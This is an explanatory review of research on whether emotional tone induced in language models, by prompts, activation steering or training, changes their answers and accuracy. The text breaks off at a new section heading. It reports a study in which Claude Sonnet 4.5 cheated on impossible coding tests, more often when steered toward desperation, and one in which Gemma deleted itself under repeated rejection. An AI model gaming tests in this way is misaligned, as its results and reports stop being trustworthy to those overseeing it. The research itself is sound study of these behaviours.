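# When emotional tone in language model output changes but decisions and accuracy do not

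## What does it mean for emotional tone to change while decisions stay the same?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in a cheerful, sad, anxious or angry tone. Researchers can induce such a tone and then check whether anything besides the wording changes, such as the option a model picks or the share of exam questions it gets right. In some experiments, the tone changes a great deal while the model's choices and accuracy hardly change.

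In a constructed example, a quiz question asks which metal is liquid at room temperature and offers (A) iron, (B) mercury, (C) copper and (D) zinc. A model answers B and explains that mercury melts at about −39 °C. When an experimenter adds an instruction to answer in a rage, the model writes that it cannot believe anyone still has to ask, that a child could manage this, and that the answer is B, OBVIOUSLY. Readers would call the second reply angry, but a script that checks only the letter would record B both times.

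Emotional tone is the emotion that readers, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or the model itself find in a text. A decision measure is anything researchers score apart from the wording, here the letter. When the tone clearly changes and the decision measure does not, the result is a tone-only effect. A tone-only effect is easy to get with the mercury question, because it has a single right answer that any current model knows. Anger would be more likely to affect the choice if the question were at the edge of the model's ability, or if it were a gamble with no right answer.

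### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the function again until the reply is complete. The prompt is the text present before the reply begins, which includes the user's question and often instructions and earlier conversation. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, while at one it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next with no emotion involved.

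The model produces both the letter B and the word OBVIOUSLY by the same procedure. Engineers do not build separate components to choose the answer and phrase it, though training may have produced some such division. The order of the text also matters because the model predicts the letter from the text before it, which includes the angry rant only if the rant comes first.

As a language model turns text into probabilities, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and researchers have found that directions in this space often correspond to concepts. An emotion vector is a direction linked to one emotion concept. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations on texts with and without that emotion. Activation steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, without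 retraining it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training that produce the assistant users talk to. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts a vast body of text well. Predicting how a story about two rivals for a job will continue requires some representation of what each of them wants, so the model comes to represent people and their states of mind. It can already serve as a crude assistant at this stage, because if the prompt looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant", the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. In post-training, developers adjust the model further so that the Assistant's lines better match what the developers want. On this view, the Assistant is something like a character in a story that the model writes, and post-training refines the character's traits.

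Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is, but they use it to explain emotional wording. They know of nothing in the post-training of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that would directly reward expressions of distress or joy, and they think the model probably predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would express. Outsiders can do little to check the claim about Claude's training. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings end up affecting the performance. The comparison fits either result in the mercury example, because an actor's rage may change what he does on stage, or he may rage and still deliver the line in the script.

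### Four possible outcomes

An emotion induction is any procedure meant to put a model into an emotional condition before or during a task. It may change the model's tone, its decision, both, or neither.

Two of these outcomes have real examples in one set of experiments. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and counted how often the model cheated. They steered the model by adding emotion vectors to its activations or subtracting them. One task was to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Without steering, the model cheated in 30% of runs. It cheated in every run when the researchers either added the "desperate" vector or subtracted the "calm" vector at the same strength. With "calm" subtracted, the model wrote interjections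 in capitals and celebrated when the tests passed, but the researchers saw no clear sign of emotion in the text with "desperate" added. They judged tone by reading transcripts and did not score it, so the examples illustrate the outcomes but don't establish how common each one is.

| | Decision changes | Decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone changes** | Sofroniew and colleagues subtract "calm": agitated text and more cheating | Tone-only effect, the subject here: the furious reply that still picks B |
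| **Tone stays the same** | Sofroniew and colleagues add "desperate": composed text and more cheating | No visible effect: a model told to be furious replies in flat prose and picks B |

The two outcomes in the right-hand column are easy to confuse. If a researcher adds an angry instruction and finds the same answers, but doesn't check how the model phrased them, the result could belong in either cell. As the lower left cell shows, calm prose does not rule out an influence on the decision.

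### Four meanings of "unchanged"

When researchers report that decisions did not change, they may mean any of four things, only one of which most readers would assume.

In the strictest sense, decisions stay the same when the model gives the same answer to every question. To check this, a researcher compares the neutral and emotional replies to each question and looks for answer flips, which are questions whose answer differs between the two conditions. If there are no flips, accuracy and average choice must also be the same, but both can stay the same even when some answers flip.

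Equal overall accuracy is a much weaker result than identical answers to every question. Suppose a model answers N questions in both conditions. Let *g* be the number it gets wrong in the neutral condition and right in the emotional one, and *l* the number it gets right in the neutral condition and wrong in the emotional one. Accuracy then changes by (*g* − *l*)/N, while the share of answers that change is at least (*g* + *l*)/N, since the model may also switch between two wrong options without affecting accuracy. With 100 questions, ten gains and ten losses, accuracy stays the same but at least 20 answers differ.

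Overall accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models at temperature zero on questions from six standard test sets. Before each question, they added a sentence to the user's message expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. They scored the replies for correctness, not tone. In most combinations of model and test set, accuracy stayed close to that of the plain question. They then recorded which emotions led to a correct answer for each question in a training set, and trained a small network to choose an emotion for each new question. This gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion for every question. That would be impossible if each question had the same result under all six emotions, so some answers must have changed between right and wrong even where overall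 accuracy barely moved.

For tasks without right answers, researchers often compare the average choice. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game from psychology in which a player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay more per draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay less but make money. The score is the number of draws from the profitable decks minus the number from the losing ones. Very different ways of playing can produce the same average score. An average of zero could mean that every run split its draws evenly, or that half the runs drew only from the profitable decks and half only from the losing ones.

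Ho and colleagues found a milder case, in which anger changed how some models searched without significantly changing their scores. They recorded when each model first picked the same deck three times in a row. With the simplest of their three agent designs, anger brought that point forward by about 11 rounds in one small model and delayed it in another. Anger did not significantly change the score over rounds 21 to 40 in any combination of model and design.

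Lastly, "stay the same" can mean that a statistical test found no significant difference. The data are then compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable one if the runs are few or vary a lot. Ho and colleagues ran each configuration 18 times at temperature one and reported that t-tests, which compare two averages against the scatter around them, showed no significant difference in most of their experiments. With 18 independent runs on each side, a difference must be nearly as large as one standard deviation of the scores for an ordinary t-test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A fair summary of such a result would therefore be "no large effect on average" rather than "no effect".

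### What a study must show

To fully establish a tone-only effect, researchers must measure the tone of the model's output and its decision in the same runs, and the measure of the decision must not depend on the tone.

Many experiments, including the study by Zhao and colleagues, measure only the emotional tone of the input, but a model may well reply calmly to an angry user. *AI with Emotions* (2025) measured the tone of the output. The researchers instructed models to write in a given emotional state, then used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether the emotion it detected in the responses matched the one requested.

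A behaviour score is not independent of tone if tone is part of what it measures. Sofroniew and colleagues also scored replies for harshness, which they define as a tendency towards unnecessary criticism or negativity. An angrier reply tends to score higher on harshness, whatever the model recommends. Recording the letter of the option a model chooses, or the deck it draws from, avoids this problem.

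Researchers most easily overlook the requirement to measure tone and decisions in the same runs. Ho and colleagues did run a manipulation check, a separate measurement showing that the induction produced the intended emotion. Each model imagined and described a scene that would arouse, say, anger, without naming the emotion, and then rated the emotion it had expressed for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). The ratings fell in roughly the right regions, but they came from 40 stand-alone trials per emotion, not from the card games. In the games, the emotional scene was in the conversation from the start, and the ratings cannot show whether anything the model wrote in round 60 still sounded angry.

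An emotion expressed earlier in a text may not still be active when the model makes a decision. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly track the emotion relevant to the current words, and they found no lasting activity that represents a particular character's mood. The model can still recover the emotion from earlier text, but researchers have to check whether it does so when it makes the decision.

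### Imitation, separate pathways and functional emotion

Suppose a study meets all three demands, and the model rages and picks B. There is more than one way to explain it.

On the imitation account, emotional wording reproduces patterns in human text and reflects no state that guides the model's other behaviour. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets out a related objection to reading much into a model's emotions: human writing contains a rich structure of emotion concepts, and a model that learns to predict it may inherit that structure without having any emotional life. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, make a similar argument about consciousness. They argue that if designers make a system to mimic the outward behaviour of conscious beings, we can no longer infer from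 that behaviour that the system is conscious without some further argument. They conclude that we should start from scepticism or uncertainty, but not that such systems lack consciousness.

The word "imitation" is disputed. Zare cites the philosopher Boisseau, who argues that language models do not strictly imitate anything, because an imitator must have some behaviour of its own to which it adds the imitation. Boisseau was writing about understanding and speech, and Zare extends the argument to emotion.

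On the separate-pathways account, partly different internal processes determine tone and decisions. The instruction to be furious would then affect the processes that shape phrasing but have little effect on those that select B. This leaves open whether the model has an emotion-like state. It might have one that affects only wording, or one that would affect decisions in some other task.

A functional emotion is an internal representation of an emotion concept that shapes a model's wording and behaviour. The term, which Sofroniew and colleagues use for what they found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not imply that the model feels anything. Because it describes causes and effects, researchers can test for a functional emotion by altering the representation and observing what the model does. Zare separates the question of what an emotion does from the questions of what it is like for the system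 that has it and how emotional states relate to one another. An angry reply that still picks B is evidence on the first question, but it does not settle whether the model feels anything.

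## How do researchers make model text emotional, and how do they check that it worked?

Researchers make a model's text emotional in five main ways: instructing the model to answer in an emotional tone, putting an emotional sentence in the user's message, having the model imagine an emotional scene, steering its activations, or training it further. Each method introduces the emotion at a different place, which affects how to interpret an unchanged decision.

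### Where the emotion enters

Researchers can prompt a model with an instruction such as "answer in a rage", which asks it to make its own reply emotional. *AI with Emotions* used instructions of this kind. This method has a weakness because the request is mostly about wording. Someone who asks for a furious answer to the mercury question presumably still wants the right metal, and developers train assistants to give people what they want. If the answer letter stays the same, the model may just have followed the instruction.

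An emotional sentence in the user's message, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, expresses the user's emotion rather than the model's. Sofroniew and colleagues examined this difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by writing eight messages in which the user's emotion was unlikely to match the reply's, including one from a user who finds AI systems unnerving. They measured the activity of emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The "loving" vector was more active at the colon in all eight cases. Activity at the colon also predicted the emotion in the first 20 tokens of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). Because the eight messages were chosen for a mismatch, they can't show how common mismatches are.

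Researchers can have the model write an imagined emotional scene, which stays in the context while the model does something else. Ho and colleagues did this before their card games. The model isn't told to stay angry, so the emotion has to carry over from the scene. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion can carry over for at least a sentence. In their test, a user said a marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then announced an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the model's late layers still differed on the identical words, and the "happy" vector was much more active before the reply in the good version. This test covered much less text than 100 card draws, so it doesn't show that the emotion would last through a card game.

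Activation steering introduces the emotion partway through the model's computation. The prompt contains no emotional words, so the model cannot be complying with a written request. This advantage weakens once the reply contains angry words.

Further training puts the emotion in the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses to compute its output. For example, developers could train a model on thousands of angry replies until it writes angrily without being instructed to. Researchers then have to compare two models instead of two prompts, and the models may differ in more than tone. If the angry replies also contain more mistakes, the model may learn to make those too. A fair comparison would need a second model trained on the same answers in neutral wording. Even ordinary training can affect how a model represents emotion. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) compared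 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after training to follow instructions. The training raised the number of neurons per layer that distinguished between emotions by an average of 4.8%.

### Building an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences each emotion. The model wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in total. Because every emotion had the same topics, a topic such as a wedding should not become part of the vector for joy. The researchers read ten for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the intended emotion.

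They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations at each layer. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged these results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion *e* to get one list of numbers, *m*ₑ.

Most of what *m*ₑ contains has nothing to do with the particular emotion. It also reflects the fact that the text is English, that it is fiction, and that Claude wrote it. The researchers removed these shared features by subtracting *m̄*, the average over all the emotions:

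*u*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m̄*

For example, suppose activations had only two numbers and there were only three emotions, with averages of (9, 4) for anger, (9, 1) for sadness and (9, 1) for calm. The overall average is (9, 2). Subtracting it removes the 9 that all the stories had in common, leaving (0, 2) for anger and (0, −1) for each of the others. The "angry" vector points from the average emotion towards anger, so adding it may make a text less calm or less happy as well as angrier.

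Some of the vectors still responded to features of text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions in which those activations varied most, keeping enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along these directions. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the final vector is

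*v*ₑ = *u*ₑ − (*u*ₑ · *p*₁)*p*₁ − (*u*ₑ · *p*₂)*p*₂ − …

where each product in brackets measures how far *u*ₑ extends along that direction. The step made measurements less noisy, but the main findings also held without it.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors track meaning or merely emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says they have taken Tylenol and feel great, and only the dose changes between versions of the message. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than at 1,000 mg, although the message contained no frightening words.

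The choice of layer and example stories can affect the result. Most of the experiments on Claude use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues applied a similar method to two small open models and found that no single depth suits both. In Gemma-4-E4B, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions was strong in early layers and collapsed later, while in Apertus-8B it was absent early and appeared at middle depths. The main direction of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of valence well in both models, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. For arousal, the correlation reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but no more than 0.21 with stories by Apertus. This suggests that a vector partly reflects whoever wrote the examples, though these results concern the vectors, not the tone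 of generated text.

### Adding the vector

To steer the model, researchers replace an activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the model's activation for one token at one layer, *v* is the emotion vector for that layer, and α is a number that sets the strength. Later layers use *h*′ instead of *h*. A negative α subtracts the emotion vector.

The same α can produce a small or large change, depending on the lengths of *h* and *v*. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore state strength as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer, measured over a large dataset. If that average is 80 and *v* has length 1, a strength of 0.5 means an α of 40.

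Other researchers scale their steering vectors differently. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from the activations of a Llama 3 8B variant on Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. They multiplied the raw vectors by a strength λ and added them at every layer. Since each layer receives activations that earlier layers have already shifted, a small λ can have a large combined effect.

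Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, steered at a single layer with strengths from 0 to 20. They built their vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They found the features activated by words that people associate with an emotion, then combined the most specific features. For fear, this narrowed 986 features to 45. Because studies build and apply their vectors differently, a strength of 0.15 in one has no fixed relation to 0.5 or 10 in another, and readers can compare only the effects on the text.

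### How far the tone moves

Diallo and colleagues asked people to rate steered text. For each of six emotions, their model answered 19 open-ended prompts at eight steering strengths. One prompt asked it to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. The final sample was 190 native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotion in text. Ten people rated the texts for each prompt, and each person rated 48 texts. They scored every text from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility.

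The table gives average ratings for three of the target emotions.

| Steering strength λ | Anger rating | Comprehensibility | Disgust rating | Comprehensibility | Fear rating | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

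Sadness rose from 1.35 without steering to 3.54 at the highest strength. Joy started at 2.57, peaked at 4.63 and fell to 3.83. Surprise did not rise. The changes in the other emotions are too large to be noise, since the six unsteered texts for each prompt were identical and their average anger ratings varied only between 0.91 and 1.08.

Much of the change in tone appears only at steering strengths where the text has already started to deteriorate. Diallo and colleagues put the safe limit at about λ = 0.15. At that strength, anger is only 0.7 points above its unsteered level on a 7-point scale, and disgust and fear are up by 1.2 and 1.3 points. The abstract reports large effects alongside this moderate strength, such as 0.616 for disgust (the maximum is 1), but that figure measures how much disgust ratings depended on the target emotion, averaged over all strengths. A measure closer to whether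 steering works is how much the effect of strength depended on the target emotion, and its value is 0.238.

Wu and colleagues used a classifier instead of human raters. They had Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B write one sentence for each of 400 neutral words while steering them towards six emotions at five strengths. The classifier labelled most unsteered sentences neutral, and its average score for the target emotion rose with steering strength in both models. This supports the main result from human raters in two other setups, although a model has little room to become incoherent in a single sentence.

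Reichman and colleagues report higher success rates, but they measured how models labeled the emotion in human-written texts. They first found the directions in which activations vary most across emotional versions of neutral sentences. They then trained a small network for each emotion to shift activations within that space, without changing the model's weights. To test this, they counted how often the target emotion was the model's top choice of label. For English texts, this share rose from 9% to 83% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 11% to 91% in OLMo 2 and from 10% to 91% in Ministral. For texts in other languages, the final shares were between 79% and 86%.

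These figures show that the researchers could change how a model labels somebody else's text, but they don't measure how emotional the model's own writing became. Success could also depend heavily on details of the method, such as how many directions the network could use. In one test with anger on English tweets, the success rate was 100% with three directions, 2.4% with five and 99.6% with ten.

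To check whether the emotional shift preserved the meaning, Reichman and colleagues compared the model's final-layer activations before and after it. Their measure is the sum of one minus the cosine similarity (which is 1 when two activations point the same way) and a penalty for the distance between them, so zero means no change. For English texts, the average was 0.22 in Llama, 0.06 in OLMo 2 and 0.10 in Ministral. However, they trained the network to keep this number low, and a small change in activations does not guarantee a small change in meaning. In one of their examples, the writer of a tweet waits in a long line and says they did *not* feel impatient. The angry rewrite keeps the line and the delay but contradicts the original by having the writer struggle to contain their frustration.

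### What each check can miss

Human ratings fit the definition of emotional tone most closely, but individual raters disagree a lot. Diallo and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. For emotions other than surprise, single raters scored between 0.24 and 0.43, and averages of ten raters scored between 0.71 and 0.87. A few people reading transcripts, as in the coding experiments of Sofroniew and colleagues, may therefore miss or misjudge a subtle change in tone.

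Classifiers are cheap to run and consistent, but they can mislabel an emotion. When Diallo and colleagues steered towards anger, their classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to over 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the anger score would have concluded that the steering had nearly failed. Human raters also saw more disgust, but they still rated anger higher. The classifier's scores must add up to 1, so a rise in one emotion lowers others, whereas people can find a text both angry and disgusted.

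Classifiers may also miss emotion in the baseline. Human raters gave the unsteered texts about 2.5 out of 7 for joy, while the classifier scored joy near zero. Readers already found these texts somewhat cheerful, so comparison texts assumed to be neutral may not be. The classifier's scores correlated strongly with human ratings for most emotions (0.985 for disgust and 0.758 for anger). But each correlation was calculated from only eight averages, one per steering strength, and almost any two curves that rise together will correlate well over so few points.

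Researchers may have the model rate statements such as "I feel tense" on a questionnaire, often one that psychologists designed for people. The model answers the questionnaire in a separate exchange from the task, so it may report tension there and then write calmly during the task, or the reverse. If the prompt says to be anxious, the model can also give the answers an anxious person would give without otherwise changing its behaviour.

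Self-rating has the same problem in a simpler form. If a researcher asks a model for an angry scene and then asks how angry the scene is, the request is still in the context, so the model may rate a bland scene highly just because the request was for an angry one. This is a reason for caution about the valence and arousal ratings that Ho and colleagues collected. A better check would give the text alone to a fresh run of the model, mixed in with neutral texts. The fresh run might still miss the same flaws as the run that wrote the text, so human ratings of a sample would also help.

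None of these checks separates tone from content. Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said while the facts stay the same, but the facts change in their examples. In the unsteered text, a 1980s family has bacon for breakfast and spaghetti for dinner. With anger steering at 0.2, the children have to wear the same clothes every day and the mother can't afford a washing machine. With sadness steering at 0.35, the father has moved from an office to a factory. Readers would find these texts angrier or sadder partly because the events are worse.

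Steering a model toward an emotion can also change the opinion it gives. Wu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to describe, as an art enthusiast, its feelings about a deeply moving painting. Without steering, the model praised the work. With anger added, it called the painting an insult that deserved scorn. If they had measured whether the model would recommend the painting, the answer would probably have flipped. A researcher looking for a tone-only effect therefore needs a task in which the answer is separate from the story or opinion that carries the emotion.

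### Why strong steering damages text

Steering adds the same vector to the activation of every token it affects. Suppose two tokens have activations of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the researcher adds a vector of length *s* at right angles to both. The cosine similarity between the two activations, which was 0, becomes

*s*² / (1 + *s*²)

It is 0.2 at *s* = 0.5 and 0.8 at *s* = 2. Tokens become more alike as the push gets stronger, whatever they originally represented. Most current models also rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, so a large emotional component shrinks everything else. Later layers then have less information about the text's subject, and they receive combinations of numbers unlike any that occurred in training.

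Damage is more likely because emotion does not seem to be confined to a small, separate part of the model. Reichman and colleagues found that on average 75% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B could individually distinguish a given basic emotion from the others with high accuracy. Many of those neurons presumably have other functions too, which a strong push could disrupt.

If accuracy falls under strong steering, the cause may be broken output rather than emotion. When Diallo and colleagues increased the strength of their surprise vector, readers found no more surprise in the text, but measures of text quality fell more steeply than for most other emotions. If a model failed an exam under this vector, surprise would not be the reason. Researchers can check for this problem by adding a random vector of the same length instead. If accuracy falls just as far, they have no evidence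 that the emotion caused the fall.

Comprehensible text also doesn't prove that the model is undamaged. The raters judged stories, descriptions and opinions, most of which had no right answer. A clear paragraph can still contain an arithmetic mistake, so a study of accuracy needs to test for damage on the kind of problem it uses.

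## Do models still answer correctly when emotion is added or removed?

Models mostly keep their accuracy when a user puts an emotional sentence in front of a question. One model also kept its accuracy after researchers trained it to stop expressing distress. But five models made more mistakes after being trained to use a warmer tone, and another became less accurate when steered towards extreme emotions.

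### An emotional sentence before the question

Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write emotional sentences, which they added to the user's message. GPT-4o wrote six sentences of five to eight words for each question, expressing different emotions about the assistant solving the problem. The sentences could be rude but could not change the facts or difficulty of the question. In one angry example, an outburst about "discussing this nonsense" comes before a question about saving for a holiday.

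The three models were Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table compares accuracy on each test set with accuracy on the plain questions.

| Test set | What it tests | Effect of the emotional sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | Very close to the plain question |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | Very close to the plain question |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a short passage | Small shifts |
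| OpenBookQA | Common sense, multiple choice | Small shifts, more often losses |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A mix of difficult reasoning tasks | Occasional drops with particular emotions |
| SocialIQA | Everyday situations between people | The widest spread, in both directions |

On GSM8K, all three models scored within half a point of their scores without added emotion, which were between 93.9% and 95%, whichever of the six emotions was used. The test has 1,319 questions, so half a point is six or seven questions, too few to attribute to emotion. A fourth model also tested on GSM8K, GPT-OSS, was less stable: anger lowered its accuracy from 94.67% to 92.87%, or about 24 fewer correct answers.

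Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference. Accuracy fell more when the whole question was paraphrased to express emotion. It fell for every model and emotion, and paraphrases expressing surprise lowered it to between 86.7% and 88.4%. There was no unemotional paraphrase for comparison, so the loss may come from the rewording, the emotion or both.

Stronger emotion made little difference either. On MedQA, Zhao and colleagues compared "I am sad" with "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad", and did the same for the other five emotions. As the wording got stronger, accuracy fell slightly for some combinations of model and emotion, and stayed flat or recovered for others. This is a fairly weak test of intensity, because the three versions differ by only one adverb in front of a medical case.

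They also checked whether the result depended on GPT-4o having written the emotional sentences. Four graduate students wrote their own sentences for 250 MedQA questions, of which 219 had a usable answer key, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with either set. The students' sentences seem to have been milder. For one question, GPT-4o's angry user was "absolutely furious", while the student's was "frustrated". With only 219 questions, each answer changes the score by almost half a percentage point, so this comparison could have missed a small difference.

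Accuracy was generally stable, except on SocialIQA, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another, and no emotion was consistently best. A plausible reason is that an emotional sentence can be relevant to a question about people. A model asked why somebody left a party might take the user's remark that they feel like crying as a clue, but the same remark would be irrelevant to a question about the price of six apples.

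Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence that a user's emotion rarely changes accuracy much. But they did not score the tone of the replies, which may also have stayed the same, so their results don't show that tone can change without affecting accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues argue for a more conservative view of emotional prompting than isolated positive examples suggest. In 2023, Li, Wang and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds emotional text to prompts to improve performance, in *Large language models understand and can be enhanced by emotional stimuli*. A 2024 paper on a method called NegativePrompt made a similar case for negative emotions. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun EmotionPrompt's sentences, so they have not refuted its measurements, but their evidence suggests that emotional wording is not a dependable way to get better answers across models and tasks.

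### Choosing an emotion for each question

Zhao and colleagues call their method of choosing an emotion for each question EmotionRL. Its small network reads a numerical summary of the question and predicts a weight for each emotion. For each training question, *r*ₖ is 1 if emotion *k* led to a correct answer and 0 if it did not. In their main setting, the target weights work out as

*w*ₖ = exp(*r*ₖ) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + … + exp(*r*₆))

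If the model answers a question correctly only when the user is sad or afraid, sadness and fear each get a weight of about 0.29, and the other four emotions get about 0.11 each. If the model is right under all six emotions, or wrong under all six, every weight is 1/6 and the question doesn't train the network to favor any emotion.

For each new question, the network picks the emotion with the highest weight, and the model answers once. Zhao and colleagues tested this on five of the six sets, leaving out BIG-Bench Hard because it has no standard training questions. EmotionRL matched or modestly beat the average of the fixed emotions on all five, and it removed the average losses that fixed emotions had caused on several of them.

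The comparison favors EmotionRL because the average includes the worst emotions as well as the best. It also doesn't show that the emotion itself helps. Any change in a prompt can affect a model's answers, and a network that selects among six neutral sentences about the weather might do just as well. Zhao and colleagues report no such control.

### Training a model out of distress

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) studied emotion in the model's own replies. When a user keeps telling Google's Gemma 3 27B that it is wrong, its replies tend to become distressed. Many of the tests use puzzles with no solution, such as reaching 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step. The user rejects each answer, for up to eight turns. Gemma begins by apologising, and in the worst cases ends up typing rows of sad faces.

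Claude Sonnet 4 measured output tone by finding the most negative expression in each reply and rating it from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high frustration. A second model rescored 260 replies, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's. In the eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of the Gemma 27B runs reached high frustration, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Rejection seems to raise frustration more than failure does, because frustration stayed flat when the user replied "Okay" or "Continue" instead of rejecting the answer, even though the puzzles were still impossible.

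Soligo and colleagues reduced the distress with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt so that the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other. To get calm replies, they added reassurance to the prompts, such as saying that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible "are both wins". They kept the replies that scored 0 or 1, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired each calm reply with a frustrated one to the same puzzle.

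Training on 280 pairs cut Gemma's rate of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs contained only number puzzles, but frustration also fell on factual questions, requests for opinions and ordinary user prompts. Training the model to imitate calm replies did not work. One version trained this way became slightly more emotional, perhaps because it wrote much longer answers, which left more room for emotional remarks.

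Soligo and colleagues compared the original and retrained models on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They report that the retrained model scored no lower on any of these tests or on EmoBench, which measures how well a model understands and applies knowledge of emotions.

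So tone changed a lot while accuracy stayed stable, but the two were measured in different conversations. Standard tests ask each question once, and no one tells the model it is wrong. Gemma's frustration averaged only 1.5 on the first turn of the eight-turn puzzles, so the original model was probably fairly calm when it took the tests. The stable scores show that the training did not damage Gemma's abilities, but they can't show whether Gemma reasons as well when distressed. The impossible puzzles can't show that either, because they have no correct answers. A better test would give both models a solvable problem after seven rejections.

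The training also reduced signs of negative emotion inside the model. Soligo and colleagues converted activations at each layer into scores for the words in Gemma's vocabulary, then used about 1,200 emotion words to calculate an average score for each emotion. They expressed these averages in standard deviations from the mean for ordinary conversations. In one frustrated conversation, the original model's anger score averaged 0.6 at the end of the first turn. The retrained model's anger and sadness scores never rose above 0.2 on the same text, so different wording could not explain the difference.

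A second experiment had similar results. When the researchers trained only layers from the 40th onwards, distress hardly fell, but training only layers 30 to 35 reduced it nearly as much as training all of them. If the method had only taught the model to choose calmer words at the last moment, changing the late layers should have been enough. Even after retraining, 38% of the model's continuations scored 5 or more when the researchers started it partway through an extremely frustrated reply.

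### Accuracy can hold while other behaviour changes

A follow-up on the same model shows that a stable test score may be a poor guide to other decisions. In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma that it could issue a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. Gemma issued the command in 49% of conversations about mathematics puzzles and 36% of those about ordinary user requests. When the user accepted the answers instead, the rate was essentially zero.

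Shah then trained Gemma on 1,868 examples in which a calm answer followed a long series of rejections. High-frustration replies at turn 20 disappeared, and self-deletion fell to 0% on mathematics and 1.6% on ordinary requests. Accuracy did not fall on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. However, the model refused 87% of harmful requests, up from 49%. It also resisted users' wrong hints more often overall, rising from 65% to 70.75%, but resisted two kinds of misleading suggestion less often.

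MMLU scores alone would not have revealed these changes. Removing the frustration may not have caused the other changes, though. The training examples teach the model to behave under pressure as it would otherwise, and that lesson could apply directly to harmful requests. The results also come from a blog post about a single model.

Dhoot and Shah found that the newer Gemma 4 got much less frustrated under the same treatment and never deleted itself. Its visible replies still became more frustrated over the turns while its written reasoning stayed dispassionate, though the error bars were wide. Dhoot and Shah did not test accuracy.

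### Training models to be warm

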